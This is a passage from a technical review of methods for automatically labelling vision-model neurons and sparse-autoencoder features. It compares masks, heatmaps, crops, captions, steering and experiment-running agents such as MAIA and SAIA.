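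The sorting adds further uncertainty. Gemma 3 27B can easily tell whether a phrase is about an animal, but many of the labels are about two things, and the model had to put each label under one heading. The paper doesn't report any human check of the sorting or include the prompt used for it. The guide to Ferrando and colleagues' published code describes programs for the overlap, CLIP and synthetic-image scores, but none for the sorting.

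### The difference between masks and heatmaps

One result holds up against most of these objections. Heatmaps produced five to seven times as many animal labels as masks did, on what the paper describes as a single set of 300 features per model. Only the marking and the sentence in the prompt that explains it changed. The explainer, photographs, steering labels and sorting model were the same, so faults in any of them should affect both counts.

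The comparison also helps to separate two causes of contextual bias. If five photographs of branches all happen to contain a bird, they contain it whichever way they are marked, so the coincidence can't explain why the explainer mentions an animal so much more often with heatmaps. The two forms of marking differ in whether the explainer can see the parts of the picture where the feature is inactive.

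The masks also provide a check on the steering labels. If steering was wrong about many of these features and they actually respond to birds, the active patches would lie on the birds. The masks would leave those patches visible, so the explainer should have named birds from the masked images too. It named an animal for only 23 features with Gemma 3 and 19 with InternVL3. This check is imperfect because a few isolated patches of plumage may look like just a brown texture, and Liao and colleagues' explainer often failed on such fragments.

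The choice of features could have exaggerated the gap. Each feature has two top-image labels, one from masks and one from heatmaps, and the paper doesn't say which the team compared with steering when it chose the 300 features. If it used the heatmap labels, it selected features on which heatmaps had done badly, so masks would look better even if the two were equally reliable overall. If it used the mask labels, the selection worked against masks and the real gap is larger than the table shows. Results for the full set of features weakly support the table. Heatmap labels overlapped slightly less with the active area than mask labels did, though they did better on generated images.

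Having people judge whether each label describes the marked region, for a random sample of features, would remove most of these doubts. Even a few hundred features would give a usable estimate of the error rate for each form of marking.

### The bird among the blossoms

The paper illustrates contextual bias with the branch feature. The explanation based on the top images described a bird on a branch amid blossoms, while the one based on steering described branches with berries. The hybrid method produced "Flowering tree branch."

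Only the branch appears in all three labels. The bird disappears when the researchers steer the encoder, even if the explainer is still given the photographs, which is good evidence that the bird was incidental. The steering label is closer to the truth than the label from the top images, but its berries may also be incidental. They appear only when the explainer is given no photographs, and the other two labels mention blossoms instead.

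The example also shows how coarse the sorting is. A count like the one above would presumably put the label from the top images under "animal" and treat the feature as a case of contextual bias, even though the label also mentions the branch. A researcher searching a list of labels for features to do with branches would still find this one. The label would mislead someone who used it to predict when the feature activates, for example by suggesting that it will stay inactive on a hedge in winter. The table doesn't separate such labels from those that mention only the animal, which would be useless for both searching and predicting.

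### A ring on a wooden table

*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* reports the clearest case from another explainer, GPT-4o. The researchers showed it a photograph of a ring against a wooden background and a copy with a heatmap marking the wood. GPT-4o described the ring, although the feature wasn't active there at all.

The researchers then tried to correct GPT-4o's description. They wrote a longer prompt that explained the heatmap in more detail, and another that included the code used to draw it, but GPT-4o still described the ring. It also did so when they removed the plain photograph and left only the copy with the heatmap. It named the wood texture only when they replaced the heatmap with a mask.

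This case involves a single picture, so the explainer must have failed to follow the marking, rather than picked up on a ring that five photographs happened to share. The failed prompts also make it less likely that a clumsy sentence about ignoring the green colour explains all of Ferrando and colleagues' results. However, the case is one published example from one model.

They were looking for things that image generators such as Stable Diffusion draw too often or too rarely, and wood texture in the background was one of their main examples of something drawn too often. If they had relied on GPT-4o's mistaken label, they would have wrongly reported an excess of rings. They wrote the labels for their published examples by hand.

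### Errors without any marking

Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with unmarked pictures in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*. A neuron that responds to cardboard cartons may get the label "cat" because cats like to sit in them. To address this, they show the explainer a second set of images and ask what the first set has that the second lacks. For each top image, the second set contains the most similar image that activates the neuron less than average. For the branch feature, a bird on water would be a good match for the bird on a branch.

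They tested this on 200 SAE features from a CLIP model, with InternVL3 and InternVL3.5 models of three sizes as explainers. Each explainer saw a grid of nine top images and proposed three labels per feature. Adding the second grid raised the average number of different labels among the 600 from 390 to 529. The new labels also predicted the features' activations on other images better for all but one of the explainers, with the largest gain, over 18%, for InternVL3-38B.

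The improvement from the extra images suggests that some of the original labels described things that merely appear alongside what activates a feature. If the labels had already described what activates the features, the extra images should have added little. But a label can also improve by becoming more specific, such as from people in general to women, and the scores don't distinguish this from correcting a wrong label. Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge that no one checked these labels by eye at any significant scale.

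The best-documented case for this view involves older methods that use CLIP to choose a label from a fixed list, not a multimodal language model. Several of these methods labeled one feature "spider" or "garden spider". Almost all of the feature's top images show a spider, but the fifth-highest shows an empty web. Generated pictures of webs activated the feature strongly, while generated pictures of spiders did not. So part of the bias comes from the choice of photographs rather than from the explainer.

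Two other cases suggest that the error does not always favour the foreground. One of the CLIP methods labelled a neuron "resort area" when "thatch palm" was the better description, naming the surroundings instead of the object. When Bouanani and colleagues used their second set of images to correct a CLIP-based method, the correction changed the right label, "elephant", to "elephant tree". The comparison images showed other animals in the same habitat, so the correction removed everything to do with animals. Ferrando and colleagues count only changes from background to animal in their table, so neither kind of mistake would appear there.

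The newest model in any of these reports is GPT-5.2, which Bouanani and colleagues used to propose labels for features of a skin-cancer model. For a feature that probably responds to streaks along a nail, several CLIP-based methods then chose the label "trichoscopic close-up", which means a magnified view of hair and scalp. The comparison images were the same kind of close-up but barely activated the feature. But GPT-5.2 saw no heatmaps, and the CLIP-based methods made the final choice. These groups have counted foreground errors with heatmaps for only two explainers, Gemma 3 27B and InternVL3-14B, both from early 2025. It is unknown whether the much stronger models of late 2026 make these errors as often.

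### Background features that an explainer got right

Explainers sometimes describe the marked region rather than the bird. Chiaburu and colleagues tested a Gemma model and 16 people on two features from bird photographs, one for branches and one for water. Gemma named both correctly, as did most of the people. On the simulation test, Gemma scored 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water, while the people averaged 0.51 and 0.63.

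Gemma read captions and activation values instead of looking at the photographs, so descriptions of squares containing the bird had low numbers attached and descriptions of squares containing branches had high ones. Two features are too few for a general conclusion, but they show that a Gemma model can ignore the main subject of a photograph when it receives the activations as numbers attached to separate descriptions rather than as colours laid over the scene.

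## The view that labels need interventions, not better pictures

A third view is that neither masks nor heatmaps can establish what a unit responds to. When two properties always occur together in the marked region, such as the whiteness of a tail and its pose, even a perfect reader of the marking can only guess which one the unit responds to. To find out, someone has to change the colour, keep the pose and measure the unit again.

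More varied photographs can sometimes show which of the two properties a neuron responds to without any editing, so interventions matter most when the collection contains no photographs with one property but not the other.

Researchers can intervene on the image and measure the unit to learn what activates it. They can also intervene on the unit and observe the rest of the model to learn what the unit does once it is active. The two answers may differ, so it matters which one a label describes.

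### An agent that runs experiments

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, introduced the system on which most later work of this kind builds. They call it MAIA. The explainer, OpenAI's GPT-4V, doesn't answer after one look at the top images. It writes short Python programs, sees the results and chooses the next experiment. Its programs can run any image through the subject model, which returns the neuron's activation and a copy of the image with everything outside the most active region darkened. They can also call four main tools:

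- **Top images** returns the 15 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that activate the neuron most.
- **Image generation** produces new pictures from a text prompt, using Stable Diffusion v1.5.
- **Image editing** changes a picture according to an instruction, using a model called InstructPix2Pix.
- **Description** asks a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which knows nothing of the earlier experiments, to describe the marked regions or summarise what several images share.

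MAIA therefore still relies on a multimodal model to read marked images, but it also gets an activation value for every picture it tries.

On the branch feature from the earlier example, a run might go like this (the numbers are made up):

1. MAIA requests the top images. Most show a bird on a branch, with the branch left bright.
2. It lists hypotheses: "birds on branches", "branches" and "blossom".
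3. It generates a bird on a branch, a bare branch and a bird on water. The activations are 6.1, 5.8 and 0.2, so the feature doesn't need the bird.
4. It edits the first picture to replace the branch with a metal railing. The activation falls from 6.1 to 0.4, so a perched bird is not enough.
5. It returns a full description and a short label, "tree branches".

Similarly, in one published run, MAIA generated images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child to test whether the wearer mattered. In another, it added antelope horns to a horse. The model's instructions are to keep experimenting "until you prove or disprove all of your hypotheses".

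### Neurons with known descriptions

Nobody knows the correct label for most real neurons, so Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic ones from two existing models. Grounding DINO draws a box around whatever a text names, and SAM turns the box into an outline. The outline serves as the active region, and Grounding DINO's confidence serves as the activation. Some neurons respond to a single thing, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two things, such as trains or instruments, as a polysemantic neuron would. Conditional neurons respond to one thing only if another is also in the picture.

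The conditional neurons illustrate the case for interventions. One marks grass, but only in pictures that also contain a dog. An explainer that faithfully describes the marked region will answer "grass", which wrongly predicts activity on grass when no dog is present. An explainer with contextual bias might mention the dog and get closer to the truth by luck. Testing the neuron on a picture of grass without a dog reveals the condition.

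Judges recruited online saw the true description of a synthetic neuron and two candidate labels, and chose the label closer to the description. They preferred MAIA's label to one from MILAN, the older captioning system, 73% of the time. Eight interpretability researchers had labelled a quarter of the neurons using the same tools as MAIA. The judges preferred MAIA's labels to the researchers' 53% of the time, and the researchers' labels to MILAN's 83% of the time.

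These are preferences, so they don't show how often MAIA was right. The comparison also pools all kinds of synthetic neurons, although the conditional ones would be the most informative here. The neurons are also simpler than many real ones, because each has to respond to something Grounding DINO can find. Rott Shaham and colleagues point out that this excludes edge detectors and neurons that respond to a spoke-like pattern in both flowers and bicycle wheels.

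### Whether the experiments improve the labels

The researchers sampled 100 real neurons from each of three vision models and evaluated the labels with a version of the synthetic-image score. GPT-4 turned each label into image prompts that should activate the neuron and prompts that should not. The researchers pooled the prompts from the different labelling methods, and a second copy of GPT-4 picked the seven that best matched each label. The table gives the neurons' mean activation on the resulting images. The experts labelled only a quarter of the neurons.

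| Subject model | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP's ResNet-50 | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA beat both automatic methods on all three models, but on two of them it barely beat CLIP-Dissect, which does no experiments. MAIA's large lead on DINO came mostly from 25 neurons in one layer, where its labels averaged 6.31 and CLIP-Dissect's averaged 0.81.

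These methods differ in more than their use of experiments, so a comparison within MAIA is more informative. When MAIA could use only ImageNet photographs, its labels averaged 3.53 on ResNet-152, 1.48 on DINO and 2.34 on CLIP's encoder. The averages were 3.56, 1.98 and 3.62 with images from Stable Diffusion, and 4.64, 1.88 and 4.34 with images from DALL-E 3, a stronger generator. Generated images generally helped, though Stable Diffusion's made almost no difference on ResNet-152. DALL-E 3 also made the images used for scoring, which may have favoured labels developed with its images. Each average covers about 25 neurons.

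The best evidence for the view comes from a test on dogs and backgrounds. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a classifier, ResNet-18, on pictures in which each of four dog breeds usually appeared against its own kind of background, then tested it on pictures with different pairings. It scored only 73.1%, partly because some of its neurons had learned to respond to the backgrounds. MAIA examined 50 informative neurons and selected 22 that it classified as responding to a breed regardless of background. A simple classifier that used only those 22 scored 83.7%.

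When GPT-4V instead chose neurons from their top images, without experiments, the result was 69.0%, no better than choosing 22 at random (70.5%). The same model did much better when it could run experiments, such as putting a dog in front of a different background. But MILAN, which also worked only from top images, reached 78.6%, so the lack of experiments can't fully explain GPT-4V's poor result. The dataset's pictures also came from a version of Stable Diffusion, which probably made it easier for MAIA to generate suitable tests.

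### Later agents

MAIA sometimes stopped too early. In one run, it generated a single underwater picture that activated the neuron more than any of the photographs had, then gave a label specific to that picture without testing anything more general. Its instructions may have encouraged this. MAIA is supposed to update its hypotheses only when an activation exceeds the earlier ones, which favours searching for stronger examples over counterexamples.

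Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) added a check for this in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. Their agent, SAIA, uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a newer image generator, FLUX.1. After reaching a conclusion, SAIA generates pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and others that should score low. If the two groups' scores don't differ enough, it studies the failures and starts again, for up to ten rounds. In one case, it first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears better in educational settings. The highest scores came from pictures of children playing with the bear, so SAIA revised its conclusion.

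SAIA explains the output of a whole recognition model, not a single unit inside it. Li and colleagues tested it on 130 models built to depend on a known property, such as a bird detector that responds fully only to birds on a beach. SAIA predicted the models' scores better than a MAIA-style agent with the same language model and tools, partly because SAIA keeps revising its description until it passes a test very similar to this one. SAIA's advantage was smaller in a separate comparison, in which GPT-4 judged which description was closer to the truth. Where the dependence was strong, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's descriptions to those of three rival methods 59% to 62% of the time.

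The gap was wider when a model depended on two properties at once, such as a bench that had to be both wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both properties in four of five such models, and the MAIA-style agent in none. When either property was enough, SAIA succeeded in one of five models and the MAIA-style agent in none. For the bench, SAIA settled on "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". An agent that has found one sufficient cause has little reason to look for another, which is a problem for labelling polysemantic neurons.

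Later agents can also edit real photographs. The original MAIA's editing tool generated a picture from a prompt and then changed it. SAIA can edit a top image directly, and so can the version of MAIA that *AnyBottle* (2026) describes for labelling SAE features. For the branch feature, the agent can replace the bird in the photograph that activated the feature and leave the rest unchanged, which is a cleaner comparison than two separately generated pictures.

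Cost has limited the use of such agents. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran MAIA with GPT-4o, which cost about $65 for 100 neurons in ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 in a vision transformer. These totals include repeat runs for neurons that got no description the first time, about 10 in ResNet-50 and 20 in the vision transformer. At those prices, labeling the 131,072 features in Zhang and colleagues' SAE would cost between $85,000 and $152,000.

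Open models would be cheaper, but the ones these researchers tried could not do the job. Some failed to write working code, and some lost track of the images when the prompt was long. Rott Shaham and colleagues had similar trouble with LLaVA-NeXT and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, which tended to describe the pictures instead of revising their hypotheses. Gemini once reported an activation of 14.21 for a cat picture that had never been generated. By October 2026, *AnyBottle* could use locally run models, with a shortened prompt, one to three edits or generated images at a time, and a limit of 25 rounds.

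### When an edit changes more than intended

Experiments with images can mislead if the picture doesn't change as requested. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that InstructPix2Pix sometimes failed to remove an object, removed the wrong one or changed too much of the scene. Stable Diffusion had trouble with requests for images such as a flagpole without a flag. The researchers told MAIA to ask for replacements instead of removals, which helped but did not prevent all the errors. If the image editing model replaces the bird and also blurs the branch, the branch feature's activation will fall, and MAIA may wrongly conclude that the bird mattered.

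One reply is that an agent can detect a bad picture. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing half of SAIA's image prompts with empty text, so the generator produced unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of these trials and either changed its approach or ignored the pictures. But an unrelated picture is much easier to detect than a subtle flaw such as a slightly blurred branch.

A generator can also be biased. Li and colleagues found that theirs almost always drew a man when SAIA requested a person wearing a tie. They then varied the share of men and had SAIA test a tie detector that responded more strongly to ties worn by men. SAIA found this dependence at every setting, but it needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men. As with the birds on branches, the pictures can't show whether the detector's response depends on the wearer's gender until SAIA requests a woman.

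Checking the conclusion on real photographs is a better safeguard. Li and colleagues did this for five properties that SAIA had found in CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8. Each effect had the same direction on real photographs as on generated images, but often a different size. For wine glasses, CLIP's average score was 0.27 with the property and 0.21 without it on generated images, but 0.21 and 0.20 on real ones. For pedestrians, YOLOv8's average scores with and without the property were 0.54 and 0.33 on generated images, and 0.49 and 0.07 on real ones.

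*Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, describes another useful control. The researchers generate images from a neuron's description, then shift, rotate and rescale them slightly and keep the version with the strongest predicted response. This selection would raise the predicted response to almost any picture, so they do the same to random photographs. Only a response stronger than the response to the random photographs supports the description.

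### Steering a blank image

Steering avoids edited photographs by changing the unit itself. Ferrando and colleagues give the vision encoder a plain white image and, at the layer where they trained the SAE, add the feature's direction at every position:

zₚ → zₚ + α dᵢ

Here zₚ is the encoder's list of numbers at position p, dᵢ is the direction of feature i (its row in the table D), and α sets the strength. The team chose α using 500 validation features. The rest of the encoder then runs as usual and passes its output to the language model. The team tells the model that the image highlights an element and asks it to complete the sentence "The highlighted element in the image is a". Black images and random noise gave results similar to those from white images.

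The method needs only one short run per feature and no image collection, so it uses far fewer resources than an agent. The table compares its labels with those from top images and those from the hybrid method, which combines the two.

| Method | Overlap | AUROC | Mean synthetic activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, steering | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.324 |
| Gemma 3, top images with masks | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.330 |
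| Gemma 3, top images with heatmaps | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.364 |
| Gemma 3, hybrid with masks | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.461 |
| Gemma 3, hybrid with heatmaps | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.505 |
| InternVL3, steering | 0.220 | 0.655 | 0.141 |
| InternVL3, top images with masks | 0.224 | 0.768 | 0.187 |
| InternVL3, top images with heatmaps | 0.201 | 0.775 | 0.183 |
| InternVL3, hybrid with masks | 0.228 | 0.823 | 0.254 |
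| InternVL3, hybrid with heatmaps | 0.203 | 0.833 | 0.252 |

Steering on its own matched the top images on overlap but did worse on generated images. It did better at a later layer of Gemma 3's encoder, but its AUROC there (0.773) was still slightly below that of masked top images (0.782).

Since the prompt requires a description even of a blank picture, the labels could have come from the prompt rather than the feature. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on 1,000 features by steering with random directions of the same length and with other features' directions. The AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.439 and 0.448, slightly below chance, and the mean activation on generated images fell from 0.353 to 0.008. The labels therefore depend on the particular direction. The overlap score separated real steering from the controls less well. It was 0.204 for real steering and 0.149 and 0.138 for the controls,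 so a label for the wrong feature gets about 70% of the score of a label for the right one.

Larger language models produced better steering labels. With everything else unchanged, AUROC and mean synthetic activation both rose from the 4B to the 12B version of Gemma 3, and again from 12B to 27B. Ferrando and colleagues expect further gains from stronger models, which is plausible. But greater size did not improve everything, since the 27B version was the one that described a bird in the blank image before any steering.

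### Steering while showing the photographs

The hybrid method adds the feature's direction to the encoder's representation of every marked top image and uses the same prompt as the method that relies only on top images. For Gemma 3, this steering raised the AUROC from 0.723 to 0.788 with masks and from 0.791 to 0.838 with heatmaps. InternVL3 improved by similar amounts. Overlap improved much less, by at most 0.005.

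Contextual bias remained common with heatmaps (38.6% of the 300 selected Gemma 3 features), probably because the bird is still in the photographs. Steering also adds the direction at every position, on the bird as well as on the branch, so it strengthens the concept without indicating where it belongs, and the explainer still has to get the location from the heatmap.

Steering can also be used to check labels from top images. Ferrando and colleagues found that top-image labels scored better on generated images the closer they were in meaning to the steering label for the same feature. A researcher with thousands of labels could use this agreement to decide which ones to inspect. Two labels that agree could still both be wrong, because the same language model wrote them and could make the same mistake twice.

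### What a steering label describes

The main objection to steering is that it may show how the language model interprets a direction, which can differ from what activates the feature. For example, when Zhang and colleagues steered a chair feature, the model produced a story about a chairman. Adding the same direction everywhere in a blank image may also put the encoder in a state that no photograph would produce. The language model still has to generate text, which may reflect only a loose association.

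Pictures generated from steering labels activate the right features more often than they would if the labels were only associations, which partly answers the objection. But labels from steering alone predicted when a feature would fire less well than labels from top images did.

Another reply is that what a unit does to the model's output is part of its meaning. In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a unit can activate strongly for a concept in the input without pushing the model's predictions towards that concept. This is easiest to see when the model is wrong. If it mistakes a wolf for a dog, a label based only on the input describes a wolf, even for units that helped produce the answer "dog". Shi and colleagues therefore match units to both the input image and the model's prediction. By this argument, steering is the more relevant test for someone who wants to change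 a model's behaviour, and image experiments are more relevant for someone who wants to know what activates a unit.

Steering also requires a language model already trained to use the encoder's output. Gemma 3 and InternVL3 have one, but a classifier such as ResNet-152 or a stand-alone encoder such as DINOv3 does not. MAIA works on any of these because it needs only an activation value for each image. A researcher could train a language model to use another encoder's output while keeping the encoder frozen, as in Gemma 3's training. The labels would then depend on how well that training went, and a property the language model had never learned to use would get a poor label however strongly the researcher steered it.

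## Heatmap, mask or crop: how the marking changes the description

Even researchers who favour interventions usually start from marked photographs. MAIA uses top-activating images with everything outside the active region darkened, and the best labels in the steering experiments came from combining steering with marked images. The form of the marking therefore matters under all three views.

### Marking in earlier systems

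MILAN, the captioning system that served as a baseline for MAIA, used masks. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues took the 15 images that activated each neuron most and marked the regions where its activation exceeded its 99th percentile. They asked paid online workers to summarise everything inside the marked regions in one sentence. Three people described each of about 20,000 neurons, and the researchers trained MILAN's captioning model on these descriptions.

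That model doesn't receive a picture with black squares. An image classifier first turns the whole photograph into many grids of numbers, and MILAN multiplies each grid by the mask and adds up the result:

pooled value = Σ (mask at position p × grid value at position p)

Grid values outside the mask drop out of the sum. By the classifier's later layers, though, each position also carries information from the area around it, so a branch position can still contain traces of the bird. Hernandez and colleagues intended something like this, and write that the model should pay "most (but not exclusive)" attention to the active region. MILAN then chooses between candidate descriptions by

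score(d) = log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

where E is the set of marked images and p(d) is the probability that a person would use the description d for any neuron at all. Subtracting the second term favours specific descriptions, such as "text on screens" over "text".

MILAN sometimes described the context instead of the marked region, so this error is older than multimodal language models, and masks did not always prevent it. Hernandez and colleagues list it among MILAN's failures, but they didn't count the cases or run MILAN without masks, so their results don't show how much the masks helped.

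Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, used crops in a system called FALCON. They located the active region with Grad-CAM and cut out the part above a threshold. CLIP then picked the five best-fitting captions for each crop from LAION-400M, a very large collection of captioned images. FALCON scores every word in those captions:

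word score = (1/n) Σ (highest similarity between crop q and any of its captions that contain the word)

The sum runs over the n crops, and a crop whose captions lack the word adds zero. Words that score above 0.08 become candidates for the label.

FALCON also looks for photographs that barely activate the unit but that the subject model otherwise represents much like the top images. It describes each of these photographs as a whole and removes the words in those descriptions from the label. For a feature that responds to the komondor, a dog with a corded white coat, this removed "dog" and "white" and left "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". For the branch feature, FALCON could use a photograph of a bird on water to remove "bird".

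Online participants judged 84% of FALCON's words relevant, but they saw the crops rather than the full photographs. They could tell whether a word fitted the crop, but not whether the crop had cut off something needed for the label.

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) argues that relying on crops limits FALCON to local concepts. Its system, Describe-and-Dissect, adds crops to the collection of whole photographs. It runs the crops through the subject model too and keeps the images, cropped or whole, with the highest mean activation. The captioning model BLIP describes each of these images, and GPT-3.5 Turbo summarises what the captions have in common. The system then generates pictures from several candidate labels to choose the best label.

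Running the crops through the subject model is a useful check, because a crop that no longer activates the neuron won't be selected. It also gives crops a large advantage when images are ranked by mean activation. The bird photograph from the earlier example has a mean of 0.5. If the feature responded to a crop of the strongest branch square as it did in the photograph, the crop would have a mean of 6 and rank above the winter hedge, which has a mean of 1. However, enlarging the square could change the response.

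Bai and colleagues also ran their system without crops, but they published no scores, only examples in which cropping had helped. Their main study with online raters can't show whether cropping improves the descriptions either, because the raters compared labels with photographs from the original collection, so a label that described the whole scene could have earned a high rating.

### Where the active region ends

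Masks and crops both need a cut-off, and different rules can mark different parts of the same photograph. Describe-and-Dissect uses Otsu's method, which splits an activation map into a low part and a high part by choosing the threshold that maximises

W_low × W_high × (μ_low − μ_high)²

Each W is one part's share of the image, and each μ is that part's mean activation. The bird photograph has fourteen squares at 0, one at 2 and one at 6. A threshold between 0 and 2 gives 0.875 × 0.125 × 4² = 1.75, while a threshold between 2 and 6 gives about 2.02. Otsu's method picks the threshold with the larger value, so it keeps only the stronger branch square. The cut-off at zero that Ferrando and colleagues used keeps both branch squares.

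A drawback of their rule is that the mask hides nothing in photographs like the winter hedge, where every patch has an activation of 1. The explainer then gets an unmarked photograph.

For SAE features, MILAN's 99th-percentile threshold would often keep the same patches as a cut-off at zero. In Ferrando and colleagues' SAEs, 25 of 8,192 features are active at each patch, so the average feature is active on about 0.3% of patches. Its 99th percentile is therefore zero, and MILAN's rule would keep every patch where it is active.

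### Masks and heatmaps on the same features

Ferrando and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They used Gemma 3 27B and InternVL3-14B as explainers to label the same features from the same top images, with masks and with heatmaps. The table gives the scores for labels from top images alone, without steering.

| Subject model and layer | Marking | Overlap | CLIP similarity | AUROC | Mean synthetic activation |
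|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle | Mask | 0.211 | 0.190 | 0.723 | 0.330 |
| Gemma 3, middle | Heatmap | 0.198 | 0.187 | 0.791 | 0.364 |
| Gemma 3, later | Mask | 0.194 | 0.188 | 0.782 | 1.453 |
| Gemma 3, later | Heatmap | 0.186 | 0.187 | 0.857 | 1.609 |
| InternVL3, middle | Mask | 0.224 | 0.199 | 0.768 | 0.187 |
| InternVL3, middle | Heatmap | 0.201 | 0.187 | 0.775 | 0.183 |

In all three comparisons, masks did better on overlap and CLIP similarity, while heatmaps did better on AUROC. Heatmaps raised the mean activation on generated images by about 10% at both layers of Gemma 3 but lowered it by 2% for InternVL3.

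Some of the gaps are tiny, and the team's significance tests compared steering, top images and the hybrid method, not masks and heatmaps. But the overlap gap is more meaningful than it looks, because even labels made by steering with the wrong feature's direction had an overlap of 0.138 in the control experiment. On Gemma 3's middle layer, the overlap scores for masks and heatmaps differ by 0.013, which is nearly a fifth of the difference between the scores for masks and those control labels.

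### Why the scores favour different markings

Like the masks, the overlap and CLIP scores count every patch with an activation above zero as part of the active area. For the CLIP score, the team also masks the photograph before CLIP processes it. A label that describes how the visible fragments look therefore has an advantage. The scores come from new photographs, so the explainer wasn't given these fragments, but it was given pictures of the same kind.

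Scoring descriptions with generated images favours heatmaps for a different reason. An image generator given "a bird perched on a branch" will draw a branch, and the branch feature will respond to it. Even "a bird" may score fairly well, since pictures of birds often include branches. These scores therefore do not fully penalise contextual bias, which was far more common with heatmaps when Ferrando and colleagues counted animal labels.

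That can't be the whole explanation if the scores cover all 7,690 features in use at Gemma 3's middle layer. The team counted animal labels among only 300 of them. Even if heatmaps had raised all 300 from an AUROC of 0 to 1, the overall figure would have risen by at most 0.04, but it rose by 0.068. Either many other features have labels with the same bias, or heatmaps also help in some legitimate way.

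Heatmaps could help by making objects easier to recognise. Suppose a feature is active on scattered patches of a dog's face. A mask may leave only bits of fur and part of an ear, which the explainer calls "brown fur". Pictures of brown fur need not contain a face, so the feature responds weakly to them. With a heatmap, the explainer sees the whole face and can name it. Liao and colleagues' results support this explanation, since their explainer often found no common concept when given several masked images at once.

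The published averages combine background features with features on main objects. Scoring them separately would help to distinguish the two explanations. The advantage of heatmaps should be largest for background features if it arises mostly because descriptions with extra context still score well, and largest for object features if it arises because whole objects are easier to recognise.

The recognition-based explanation would also fit InternVL3's smaller AUROC gap of 0.007. InternVL3's encoder divides the picture more coarsely than Gemma 3's, so a mask leaves larger pieces visible. But the two comparisons also used different explainers, which could account for the difference equally well.

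### Captioning each square separately

Chiaburu and colleagues took cropping furthest by replacing each square of the photograph with a caption written by LLaVA 1.5. To label a unit, Gemma receives 80 captions from five of the photographs that activate it most strongly, along with the unit's activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10. In the simulation test, Gemma predicts the activations for 160 new captions, half from five other strongly activating photographs and half from random ones.

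In a published example, Gemma 4 12B labeled a feature as responding to green vegetation. A square of grass had an activation of 5, a curled leaf had 6, and a patch of feathers had 3. But a square that LLaVA described as blue sky with white clouds also had 6, which the label doesn't explain. Perhaps LLaVA's description left out some leaves, or perhaps the feature responds to more than vegetation. The label still scored 0.76. Gemma predicted 9 for several squares with a true activation of 5, but correlation depends mainly on the pattern of activations, not their exact values.

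Separate captions don't always keep the bird apart from the branch. One caption in the same example describes "a yellow and black bird perched on a branch". A sixteenth of a photograph can contain both, so the explainer can't tell from that square which one matters. It has to rely on other squares that contain only one. A finer grid would separate them more often but would give LLaVA smaller fragments to identify. Chiaburu and colleagues tried several sizes and chose 4 by 4 as a compromise.

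They also tested Gemma models of different sizes on 100 features from one SAE, trained on bird photographs:

| Explainer and simulator | Mean simulation score |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 2B | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4, 4B | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.33 |
| Gemma 4, 12B | 0.35 |
| Gemma 4, 26B | 0.33 |
| Gemma 4, 12B, with shuffled captions | −0.01 |

Scores hardly improve beyond the 4B version of Gemma 4. A likely reason is that a larger language model can't recover details that LLaVA left out, though the features may also be hard to describe. Each model both wrote the labels and predicted the activations, so the table doesn't show which task the smallest models performed poorly on.

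Even vague labels could produce the collapse with shuffled captions, because LLaVA also wrote the captions used for scoring. If it calls bark "a rough surface" every time, the label "rough surfaces" may predict the activations well without mentioning trees. Many of the labels were vague. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the most common words in them were mostly generic, which is unsurprising when the captioner is told to describe textures, shapes and colours.

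Their user study tested whether Gemma's scores agree with people's. The researchers kept 16 of the 21 participants, excluding those whose explanations for both features were missing or very vague. The participants saw whole photographs with a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each square. This is closer to a heatmap than to a crop, since the bird remained in full view. Most still named the branches and the water. One participant linked the activation to the branches and the area around the bird, but thought it might relate to the animal's habitat or size.

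The participants then predicted the scores for 20 new photographs. On the 14 where the feature was active, Gemma's simulation scores and theirs had a correlation of 0.62, with an interval wide enough to include anything from weak to very strong agreement. On the six with no activity, Gemma correctly predicted zero for four, and seven of the 16 participants got all or almost all of the six right.

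The study provides some support for the simulation score, but it can't show whether captions work better than marked pictures. Gemma and the participants differed in much more than the form of marking, and Chiaburu and colleagues didn't give masks or heatmaps of the same features to any explainer. They point out that recent multimodal models could do both the labelling and the prediction directly from the images.

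### What each marking hides

Every form of marking removes information that the explainer needs to label certain units correctly. The last column of the table gives judgements based on what the explainer can see, not measured results.

| Marking | What the explainer loses | Units most at risk of a poor label |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | The true colours under the overlay | Background features, because the main subject stays visible |
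| Mask | The surroundings, the outline of partly active objects and differences in activation | Features active on scattered parts of an object |
| Crop | The surroundings, the position in the frame and the original size | Features for position, size or layout |
| Captions of squares | The picture itself, including shapes that cross several squares | Features for fine detail or large shapes |

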